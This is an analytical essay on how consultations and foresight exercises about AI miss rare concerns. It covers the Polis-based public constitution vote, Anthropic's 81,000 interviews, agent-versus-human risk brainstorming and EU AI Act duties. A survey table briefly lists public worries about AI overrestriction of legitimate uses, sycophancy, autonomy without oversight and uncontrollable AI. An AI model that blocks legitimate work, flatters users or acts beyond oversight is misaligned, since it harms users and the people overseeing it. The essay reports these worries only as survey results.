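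A count can also make a decision easier to accept. In a separate Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use AI. If a company adopted one suggestion out of 1,000 because its staff found it interesting, the people behind the other 999 could reasonably ask why theirs were passed over, and a vote would give the company an answer. Huang and colleagues point out that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure, though they avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

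### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. A model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as the less threatening one, and these choices guide further training. Anthropic had written its own list, but for the experiment it asked members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

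A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But far fewer people would have met both conditions than had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people with their own worries about AI.

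Participants used Polis, an open-source website that shows each person short statements by other people. They could agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. After casting 30 votes, they could add a statement. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants wrote another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

This fixes one weakness of counting mentions. If only one person thinks of an idea, others can still read it in Polis and may well agree, even though they would never have thought of it.

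Something like this seems to have happened with disability. In at least three statements, participants asked for AI to be accessible to people with disabilities or understanding of them, and a combined version became one of the 75 rules in the public's constitution. Anthropic's own constitution discouraged discrimination but had no specific rule on accessibility. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions and tested both for social bias. The model with the public's rules was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. So a vote can preserve a concern that few people raise, if most people agree with it once they read it.

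### How Polis measures agreement

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. *Polis*, a 2021 paper by the tool's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, explains that the program fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together, and divides the participants into two to five groups, using whichever number separates them best. The program doesn't analyse the wording of the statements, so it works in any language.

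The American participants formed two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. The result is the statement's group-informed consensus, which Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. To estimate each share, Polis adds one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes before dividing, so two agreements out of two votes give an estimate of 75 percent instead of 100.

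In an invented example, group A is twice as large as group B, and most people in group B share a computer with relatives. Both groups vote on three rules for a chatbot.

| Proposed rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters who agree | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Hide old conversations until the user asks for them | 20% | 90% | 43% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
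| Begin with a reminder of the last conversation | 90% | 20% | 67% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

A simple majority vote would put the reminders first, even though the reminders could show relatives what someone in group B had been asking about. Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group by moving the reminders below the harmless rule about length. But the rule that group B needs also scores 0.18. Multiplying lets each group block what it dislikes, but a group can get what it needs only if the other group wants it too.

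Huang and colleagues accepted only statements that scored at least about 0.723. A statement reaches that score if about 85 percent of each group agree with it, or if one group is unanimous and 72.3 percent of the other agree. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Suppose 40 percent of each group agree with a rule about screen readers, 5 percent disagree and 55 percent pass because they have never used one. The rule scores 0.16, although hardly anyone objects to it.

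Very small minorities can't even block a statement. If ten of the 1,002 participants share an unusual problem, they will probably vote like other people on most subjects, so Polis will put them in one of the large groups, where they make up 3 percent at most. Most of them may never see the statement that matters to them. The organisers kept 275 statements, which received about 139 votes each on average, so only one or two of the ten would have voted on each statement.

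Polis also shows popular statements more often. The chance that a statement appears next depends on the square of its support so, other things being equal, a statement with 80 percent support is 16 times as likely to appear as one with 20 percent. Small and colleagues partly offset this by giving extra weight to new statements and to those that help distinguish the groups.

### The statements that disappeared

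The organisers removed about three quarters of the participants' statements because they were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly written to understand. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. Removing duplicates loses little, but "irrelevant" is a matter of judgement. The organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report crimes has become a practical question. The engineer's objection to the magnetic tattoo similarly removed a social question because of a technical limitation that might be temporary.

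No vote total is an obvious cut-off for accepting rules, so Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then accepted the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas. That produced the cut-off of 0.723. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below it.

Some, including "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion", failed because few people agreed with them. Others divided the groups, such as the statements that AI should put the common good before individual preferences and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The organisers had written both of these, along with a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, which is also missing from the 75 rules. Readers of the constitution alone would not know that these questions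 had come up.

Participants could not indicate how much a rule mattered to them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted every accepted statement equally although some were probably more important than others. Small and colleagues plan to let people mark a statement as important to them. This could help group B in the invented example, because a report could show that few people wanted old conversations hidden but that those few cared intensely.

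Wide agreement can also be a sign that a statement has little content. The public's constitution includes instructions for the model to choose the response that is "most worthwhile", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". These are hard to vote against and reveal little about what worried participants. Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that using language models with Polis creates "illusions of consensus". She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because he saw no connection between the statements people supposedly agreed on. Polis's developers have also experimented with using Claude to summarise comments and write new ones that are likely to win consensus. Connor expects this to produce generic statements, further removed from what any participant meant.

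Her criticism fits some of the chatbot rules well, but consensus in Polis can be specific. In a 2015 consultation in Taiwan, supporters and opponents of the taxi service Uber agreed that its drivers should have liability insurance. Connor also found no other public complaint like the Dutch one.

### What each group distinctively thinks

Polis partly makes up for what the consensus score leaves out by listing, for each group, the statements that its members are much more likely to support than other people are. In the invented example, people in group B are 4.5 times as likely as those in group A to want old conversations hidden (90 ÷ 20), so that rule is near the top of group B's list despite its low consensus ranking. Polis also accounts for how many people voted, so a handful of votes can't put a statement on the list.

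Huang and colleagues published a chart of the most distinctive statements for each of their two groups. In Stirling's terms, the chart opens up the question that the constitution closes down. But they trained the model only on the consensus statements, so the chart could inform readers but did not affect the chatbot. Publishing distinctive statements also helps only groups that Polis can detect, so ten people with an unusual problem would not get their own list.

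### 81,000 interviews sorted by Claude

Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude asked each person a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. In total, 80,508 people from 159 countries completed an interview, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this was the largest qualitative study ever.

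Reading all the interviews at ten minutes each would take one person more than six years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude sort them. Claude assigned each person's hopes to one main category but could attach several labels to their concerns. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and about 11 percent raised none. Anthropic lists 13 leading concerns.

| Concern | Share of people | What the label includes |
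|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | False information, and the work of checking for it |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI making decisions without oversight |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Loss of skills and critical thinking |
| Governance | 14.7% | Missing laws, unclear liability |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Deepfakes, propaganda |
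| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Tracking, authoritarian control |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Hacking, fraud, weapons |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Less value for human expression |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | AI that blocks legitimate uses |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Loneliness, compulsive use |
| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | Uncontrollable AI, human extinction |

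Anthropic devotes one sentence to "a long tail of other concerns". Its examples are bias and discrimination (5 percent), intellectual property and data rights (4 percent), environmental costs (4 percent), harm to children and vulnerable groups (3 percent), democracy (3 percent) and geopolitics (2 percent). Even the smallest of these, at 2 percent of 80,508 people, is a worry that about 1,600 people share. In the chatbot stories, the long tail meant worries that only one person out of 106 had.

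The interviews almost certainly contain much rarer concerns. A random sample of this size would have a 95 percent chance of including a worry that only one person in 27,000 would raise. Anthropic's sample was not random, but it was so large that thousands of people probably mentioned something unusual. Readers of the results can't see those answers because Claude gave them either a broad label or none.

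A broad label can hide a concern, as a topic model can. One British interviewee feared that if nobody had to sit and decide to harm someone else, people could "sleep better despite doing more harm". This worry is about conscience and would apply to people who believed they were doing right. Anthropic files it under malicious use, along with scams and hacking. Anthropic printed the remark, but readers can't tell whether one person or 500 had the same worry.

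Even a common concern may have no category of its own. In a separate analysis, Claude searched the whole of each interview for particular benefits and harms. It found that 18 percent of people mentioned "illusory productivity", for example because employers expected more work once AI had made it faster. This would be the fourth most common concern in the table if it had a category there. Some of these people may have been counted under unreliability, which includes the work of checking AI's output. The share who complained about unreliability also rose from 27 to 37 percent in this analysis, so percentages from such a study depend on how answers are sorted as well as on what people said.

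When Anthropic subdivided one of its categories of hopes, it found that a few people wanted a romantic connection with AI. About 14 percent of those interviewed mainly wanted AI to help them change or feel better, and 5 percent of that group wanted such a connection, which is roughly 550 people, or 0.7 percent of everyone interviewed. Subdividing concerns in the same way would probably reveal many unusual ones.

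The interviews also missed some concerns. The participants were Claude users who chose to be interviewed, so the study left out people who refuse to use AI and people harmed by others' use of it. The interviewer asked what people wanted from AI before asking how its development might go against that vision or their values. This order probably encouraged people to describe the opposite of their hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of participants and the order of the questions may have affected the results.

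Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), which analyses the same interviews, warns that its measures depend on what respondents "happen to mention" and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys that ask about each subject directly. Such surveys would give more accurate percentages for known concerns, but a fixed list of answers would leave no room for new ones.

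### What organisers could publish

Organisers could avoid many of these losses with little effort, because they already have the answers. They could publish every statement they remove and their reason for removing it. For the chatbot vote, that would mean about 850 short statements, which one person could read in under four hours at 15 seconds each. Huang and colleagues released anonymised data from the process and suggest that others use it to find out which statements people tended to pass on, an analysis they did not do themselves. If many people passed on a rule, that might be because only a few knew enough to judge it.

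Organisers could also report, in one line, how many concerns came up exactly once and how many came up exactly twice. Readers could then use Chao's formula to estimate the minimum number of missing concerns.

For interviews, Anthropic could have Claude write out each concern in a full sentence before labeling it, and then list the sentences that resemble no others. People would need to check this list against the transcripts, because sorting errors matter much more for rare concerns. If Claude wrongly finds a particular concern in one interview out of 1,000, that adds about 80 false cases. This makes little difference to a concern with 20,000 mentions, but the false cases would far outnumber the real ones for a concern that only ten people raised. A researcher could read all 90 passages in an afternoon and keep the ten real ones.

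Quotations chosen because they are typical are a poor substitute for such a list. Anthropic had Claude pick out representative quotes, and its website has a "Quote Wall" that visitors can filter by region, hope or concern. The filters help people who already know which concern they want to read about. A random sample of the answers that fitted none of the categories would be more useful for finding new concerns.

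Publishing rare answers risks identifying the people who gave them. Thousands of people worry about their jobs, so a short quotation about unemployment is unlikely to identify anyone. A fear that comes from a rare illness or an unusual job might. Anthropic removed identifying details and had people review the quotations before publishing them. For the rarest answers, organisers could publish a paraphrase that explains how the harm would happen and leaves out everything about the person who described it.

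## AI agents, experts and laypeople compared on the same task

AI interviewed people in Anthropic's study, but it can also act as a participant. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, experts and laypeople use the Futures Wheel to look for risks from the same four uses of AI. Each agent was a language model instructed to act as a workshop participant.

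The four uses were at different stages of development. Chatbot companions were already common. Soft toys that answer children's science questions existed in early versions. Griefbots, which imitate a dead relative using old messages and other records, were in small trials. The fourth, a "death app" that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers, was only an idea. Other researchers had advised against simulating the future of technologies at such an early stage, and Fröhling and colleagues wanted to see whether AI agents could do it.

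### A griefbot on the Futures Wheel

Suppose griefbots become common. In the first round, participants ask what would happen next, and one answer is that families start talking to the griefbots every day. In the second round, they ask what would follow from that. Relatives might disagree about how someone is using a griefbot, and some might sue. In the third round, participants look for effects on society as a whole, such as overloaded courts.

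Each answer can have several consequences, so the wheel grows quickly. In one wheel for the chatbot companion, six agents produced 19 first-order, 60 second-order and 100 third-order consequences.

A branch of the wheel becomes less likely with every step, like Coates's chain from television to divorce. It can also become less specific to the technology. Few technologies could make a family argue over what a dead father's avatar may say, but many could overload the courts. The published lists keep only the end of each branch, so the entry closest to this quarrel is "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". A company designing a griefbot would probably learn more from the quarrel in the middle of the branch.

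### The agents and the people

Each run of the exercise used six agents, each with a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 percent of the third-round answers were risks and hardly any were benefits.

Each agent completed the three rounds separately, seeing its own earlier answers but not those of the others, and then sorted its third-round answers into risks, benefits and unclear cases. A language model compared the six lists of risks and removed duplicates. Fröhling and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times for each use of AI. A typical run took less than two minutes and cost about seven cents.

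An average run for the toy produced 86 third-round consequences. The agents classified 32 of these as risks, and 27 remained after duplicates were removed. For the griefbot, the figures were 110, 58 and 47, and those for the other two uses fell in between.

The human participants were 42 experts and 42 laypeople in the United States. The experts were matched to technologies by job. Psychologists considered the griefbot, doctors and nurses considered the death app, and the experts who considered the toy were mostly teachers. Everyone worked alone, using an on-screen wheel. Six experts and six laypeople considered each technology without help. For every technology except the chatbot companion, another six experts and six laypeople could ask a chatbot for ideas or press a button that suggested consequences. The researchers then sorted people's answers and removed duplicates in the same way as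 for the agents.

### How many risks each group found

Fröhling and colleagues report that unaided experts identified 7 to 17 risks per use, unaided laypeople 14 to 20, and the agents 27 to 47. The comparison is less clear in their appendix, which sorts the risks by topic. The agents' numbers are lower there because they count the risks on the lists that experts later rated.

| AI use | Agents | Experts alone | Laypeople alone | Experts with AI help | Laypeople with AI help |
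|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 25 | 30 | 14 | – | – |
| AI toy | 27 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Griefbot | 32 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 33 |
| Death app | 26 | 7 | 20 | 32 | 23 |

The range of 7 to 17 leaves out the chatbot companion, for which six unaided experts apparently named 30 risks, more than the agents' 25.

Even these counts are doubtful. The appendix also lists the risks identified by people, with only 4, 7, 13 and 9 from unaided laypeople for the four uses, and 10, 7, 5 and 11 from experts. The combined totals are 14, 14, 18 and 20, which match the table's counts for laypeople alone, so the laypeople's column probably includes the experts' risks. The source of the experts' column is unclear. If the printed lists are complete, the agents produced more risks than either unaided group for every use.

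The total number of agent risks that experts rated is also unclear, because the printed lists contain 103 and the breakdown by topic contains 110. The higher figure is probably right, because seven specialists later reviewed 85 agent risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app. That matches the breakdown (27 + 32 + 26), whereas the printed lists contain only 82 for those uses. Fröhling and colleagues call the printed lists "representative", so they may have left out seven risks.

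The agents had 30 runs per use, while each person had one sitting. The 27 to 47 risks appear to be averages for a single run, with six agents against six people, so the extra runs matter less to these counts than they might seem to. But agents don't get tired or bored. Even if the highest count is right, no unaided group produced more than five risks per person, and interviewers have found that people list many more items when asked to continue. A fairer test would pay people to spend longer on the wheel.

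Some of the agents' risks are also hard to tell apart. The program removed only entries with exactly the same meaning, and in one run it removed just two of 27. The toy's list has separate entries for a decline in critical thinking, underdeveloped analytical skills and deficiencies in critical reasoning. The human lists have repeats too, such as two entries in the laypeople's griefbot list about a greater need for counselling. Merging such entries would lower all the counts, but probably the agents' most, because so many of their chains end in the same few outcomes, such as strained health services.

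### What the raters thought

A panel of 170 experts rated the risks that the AI agents named, and a separate panel of 120 rated those that people named. Neither panel knew where the risks came from. The first panel judged 93 percent of the agents' risks systemic, meaning roughly that the harm could spread across a society or a market. For unaided people, the share was between 12 and 43 percent in most groups, although every risk that unaided experts named for the death app was rated systemic. For people with AI help, the share was 43 to 63 percent.

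The gap is much smaller in the averages of the individual ratings. For the toy, raters judged the risks that agents identified to be systemic in 86 percent of ratings, against 68 percent for those that unaided people identified. The figures were 78 and 52 percent for the griefbot, and 78 and 63 percent for the death app.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the task and how the risks were worded. In the third round, the researchers explicitly asked the agents for systemic consequences and gave them much the same definition that the raters would see. One layperson described a griefbot risk as "Loneliness / vicious cycle". The agents listed loneliness increasing "among large segments of society", with higher mortality as a result. The concern is much the same, but the agents' version sounds systemic because it mentions the scale.

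The raters also had to pass a test by agreeing that a sample risk was systemic, which may have excluded people who use the word more strictly. The two specialists who reviewed the death app disagreed on how many of the agents' risks were systemic, with one saying 58 percent and the other 92 percent.

A risk can also matter without being systemic, as with the violent former partner in the smart-meter example. Raters' answers about novelty are better evidence of whether the agents reached the long tail. The table gives average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

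| Statement about the risk | Toy: agents / people alone | Griefbot: agents / people alone | Death app: agents / people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have not heard about it before | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| It is not thought about a lot | 3.02 / 3.21 | 3.06 / 2.97 | 2.94 / 2.99 |
| It is present only in this AI use | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| I would need to understand many aspects before engaging with it | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

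Fröhling and colleagues write that the risks people identified scored low on novelty, mostly between 1 and 2.3, but these figures from their appendix contradict that. Agents and people both scored near the middle of the scale on the first two statements, with no statistically significant differences between them. On a related question, raters found the agents' risks for the griefbot more original than people's. For the toy and the death app, people's risks were more specific to the technology and easier to engage with. For all three technologies, raters thought they would need to understand less to engage with people's risks than with the agents'.

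A list of 27 risks would score low on novelty if raters knew 25 of them well, even though the two they had never heard of might be the most valuable. Publishing the risks that scored highest on the second statement would help, since that is the closest the raters came to judging whether a risk is in the long tail.

All of these ratings are opinions, since nobody knows yet how griefbots will affect families and the death app hasn't been built. The ratings are hard to treat as forecasts, because on average the raters placed the agents' griefbot risks a little below "likely", even though the list includes a collapse of the legal and moral frameworks that govern personal identity. The chatbot companion would be the easiest case to check in a few years, because people already use it widely.

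### The child who tells only the toy

The agents' rated lists included no environmental risks, and the experts and laypeople named none either. The agents' lists for the first three uses each contained at most one political risk. Fröhling and colleagues' breakdown of the risks people named includes a few political and economic ones, such as one layperson's worry that sales of the toy could fall, although they say that people named none of either kind.

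The researchers then interviewed seven specialists, whom they call domain leaders, although four were doctoral students. Each specialist reviewed the risks for one technology. The specialists rejected risks that seemed vague, positive or limited to individuals, as well as risks that the technology was unlikely to cause or that would apply to any AI system. One specialist said of an entry about privacy that "data breaches happen all the time".

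The specialists also added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell only the toy that someone was harming them. A teacher who heard this would be expected to act, but the toy might tell nobody. Another was that children attached to the toy could grieve when the manufacturer discontinued it. A third was that some communities might object to a toy that interests girls in science. The specialists also mentioned electronic waste, the only environmental risk in the comparison.

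For the griefbot, specialists added that someone could use sensitive data about a death for blackmail, and that the avatars might take over arranging funerals. For the death app, they worried that local governments could use it to pressure vulnerable people, and that women with poor access to healthcare could be steered towards assisted dying.

The concern about abuse is the kind of result a search for rare impacts should produce. It makes clear who would be harmed and how, and suggests a remedy that a manufacturer could start designing now. The closest entry on the agents' list is "child developmental monitoring becomes ineffective at scale", which few readers would connect with an abused child.

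But the 19 risks don't prove that specialists can find things that agents can't. The specialists were looking for gaps in an existing list, which is easier than starting from nothing, as several of them said. They also saw only one list per technology, not the output of all 30 runs, so an agent may have mentioned abuse in a run they never saw. Not every addition was new, either. One specialist feared a black market in assisted dying, but experts with AI help had already named underground services. Another addition, that policy debates overlook how families experience death, is more a criticism of the debates than a risk of the app.

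### Sameness in the answers of language models

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and tend to produce the answers most typical of it. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that the risks their agents generate are therefore recombinations of what people have already anticipated and "not truly novel". A long list from such a model could still consist mostly of common concerns.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79 percent of the sets of answers from one model to the same request, the average similarity was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river. Combining several companies' models may therefore add less variety than expected.

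Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) think this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they found that answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express quite different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most of them came from a language model.

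In their own test, they collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. The answers contained 37 different comparisons. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers, but there was also a long tail of 23 comparisons that each appeared in fewer than seven. However, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. Answers with a single metaphor rarely used anything other than the river.

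People, too, usually list the obvious ideas first. This is a reason to use the Futures Wheel, which asks each agent for several consequences at every step. Rewording the question given to a model may help less. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unconventional metaphors, the most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

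### Can better instructions produce more variety?

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's 89.

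Deng and colleagues then gave each session a different character to play. Using famous fitness entrepreneurs raised the total to 164 combinations. Using randomly chosen ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised it to 208, the same as for people. When the researchers also told the model to draft short ideas and revise them to be more distinct, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196. A similar revision step didn't help people.

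The ordinary characters probably worked because each session began from a different part of what the model had learned. The six attitudes in the griefbot study vary the starting point much less. An alarmed agent and an enthusiastic one may both think of families talking to avatars and differ only over whether that is bad. The mix of topics hardly changed from one run to the next. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that future agents could play caregivers, activists or health workers, which fits this evidence better than assigning them attitudes.

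Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, used language models to simulate writers with the same age, education, first language and other details as real ones, then asked both groups for creative metaphors. The best model's metaphors were only 75.3 percent as diverse as those of people working without AI. Making the models' choices more random helped a little, but the only model that became much more varied did so partly because about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

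The two studies used different tasks and measures. Dong and Yakura measured similarity numerically, and Deng and colleagues show that such measures can exaggerate the variety in people's answers. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity score of 0.37 because the wording differed, while a model's suggestions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. Counting combinations, however, only measures variety within categories the researchers already have, so a model could fill all 810 combinations without proposing a kind of product that nobody had thought of.

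Variety is not always useful. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes a comparison in which people's product ideas were more varied than GPT-4's. People and GPT-4 produced the same number of novel and appealing ideas, but people produced more that were novel and of low quality. A company can discard an unappealing product idea, but someone looking for harms has to be more careful with odd answers, because one that sounds silly may describe a real danger.

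A newer model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Fröhling and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, mainly because it was cheap and fast. In a trial, the larger GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run instead of 81, but it too almost never mentioned the environment. Deng and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol started from a narrower range of ideas than GPT-4o. In groups of ten, its first ideas covered an average of 4.2 of 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. Much more capable models have appeared since. Deng and colleagues' results with ordinary characters suggest that good instructions could matter at least as much as the choice of model.

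### Breadth and the long tail

The agents' lists are broad in that they include many entries about society as a whole, but those entries aren't necessarily rare. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred people about griefbots and counting how many raise each of the agents' risks. If a fifth of them mention loneliness, it isn't in the long tail, regardless of how many agents name it.

Running the agents more often helps only with ideas that the model is reasonably likely to produce. New risks became scarcer after about 20 runs, but this shows only that the model was producing fewer new ideas under those instructions. If a risk has a one percent chance of appearing in a run, 30 runs have a 26 percent chance of including it, and 299 runs have a 95 percent chance. At seven cents each, 299 runs would cost about $21. But if each run has only a one in 100,000 chance of mentioning the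 child who tells nobody but the toy, a 95 percent chance would require about 300,000 runs and cost $21,000, more than a few conversations with people who work in child protection.

Reading the output is a bigger problem than paying for it. Even 299 runs would produce between 8,000 and 14,000 entries, most of them repeats. A program that merged similar entries could easily lose the rare ones, as the topic model did with crowd ratings. Researchers could first search all 30 existing runs for the 19 risks the specialists added. If most of those risks are there, the problem is how the researchers choose what to show people. If they are missing, the agents probably need different instructions or better information.

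Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement, and some of the specialists liked having a list to react to. But seeing AI's ideas first can narrow the range of ideas people come up with. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, writers who received ideas from AI wrote more similar metaphors than writers without AI. When AI only polished the explanation of a metaphor the writer had already thought of, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before. Raters gave individual writers higher marks when AI had supplied the ideas, so participants may prefer the method that makes the group's answers more alike.

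Organisers could avoid this by having specialists write a list before they see the agents' list, and then letting them add to their own. Organisers could then distinguish what the specialists knew without help from what the agents' list prompted.

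## European risk rules and the proposal to add scenarios

European law requires many companies and public bodies to look for the risks of AI. No provision specifically requires them to look for risks that few people would mention, but the law doesn't let them ignore such risks either. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a risk by how probable and how severe a harm is, regardless of how many people have thought of it. Which risks assessors find will depend on who the assessors are, whom they ask and what they consider foreseeable.

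Three relevant duties come from the AI Act and a fourth from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services. In the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. Recitals are the non-binding explanations printed before the articles of an EU law.

| Duty | Who must assess | What they must consider | Must they hear affected people? | Position in December 2026 |
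|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (AI Act, Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | No | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Fundamental-rights assessment (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Harm to each group that the system is likely to affect | No, but a recital says they could | Starts in December 2027 |
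| Systemic-risk duties (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Possible systemic risks across the EU | No | In force since August 2025 |
| Yearly assessment (DSA, Article 34) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content, and harm to rights, elections, health and children, among other things | No, but a recital says they should where appropriate | In force since 2023 |

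Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a system in mid-2027 and never have to look for its rare effects.

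Many products will never face these duties. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as examples of high-risk uses. A griefbot would probably not be high-risk, so Article 9 would not require its developer to consider whether families might quarrel over it.

### Which risks are reasonably foreseeable

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using a high-risk system as intended, and to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

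The Act doesn't define a reasonably foreseeable risk. The phrase could mean a risk that the provider's own engineers would think of, which would exclude most of the long tail, or one that a careful provider would have learned about by asking the people exposed to it, which would include much more. The second reading seems better, because Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, whose problems engineers may not know about. But the duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between the two readings.

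*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes adjusting the Act's requirements to how severe and uncertain a risk is. Under this approach, a provider would probably have to search harder for unusual problems in software that marks university entrance exams than in software that screens applicants for a weekend job.

Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the design of the system or by supplying technical information. Suppose most employers in a city buy software that sorts job applications, and all the programs reject people with gaps in their careers. Each provider could argue that its product causes only a small part of the problem, and that redesigning it would not get these people hired elsewhere.

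Providers must also use data they collect after a system goes on sale to evaluate "other risks possibly arising". The data could reveal effects that nobody imagined, but only after people have suffered them and only if the provider collects the right data.

The rules may even discourage companies from looking for risks, because a company that never asked about a risk may be able to claim later that it was unforeseeable, while a company with a written record of the concern can hardly do so. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating a failure to ask exposed people as a breach in itself, but the Act does not define it as one.

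### Whether anyone must ask the people affected

In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025) went through all 180 recitals of the AI Act and found 12 that propose some kind of participation by people who use or are affected by an AI system. Eight suggest informing people, for example telling workers that their employer will use a high-risk system on them. Five suggest consulting or involving people, and one of these five also suggests informing them.

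Ullstein and colleagues then compared the recitals with the articles. The articles require companies to inform people in several situations, but no article on high-risk systems requires anyone to consult them. Only Article 95 explicitly suggests that stakeholders participate, and it concerns voluntary codes of conduct. Ullstein and colleagues conclude that the Act's legal requirements for participation are limited.

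The gap is clearest in the fundamental-rights assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups a system is likely to affect. *Article 27*, which contains the binding duty, doesn't mention involving stakeholders.

Article 27 still has the most useful requirement for finding rare impacts. A deployer must list the categories of people its system is likely to affect and then the specific risks to each. A group that makes up one percent of the public gets its own entry, so the deployer considers its risks separately from everyone else's. However, if the deployer forgets a group, it will also miss the risks to that group. In similar cases, deployers may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, so an omission could spread from one organisation to many.

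EU data protection law goes further than the AI Act by requiring an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The 2026 amendments let a deployer include relevant parts of that assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, which may therefore indirectly reflect some people's concerns.

A duty to consult would help only if it specified what organisers must do with the answers. Otherwise, a deployer could comply by surveying 1,000 people and reporting their top five concerns. Ullstein and colleagues suggest giving affected people more demanding roles, such as helping to decide which risks count as foreseeable and how much remaining risk is acceptable.

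### General-purpose models and online platforms

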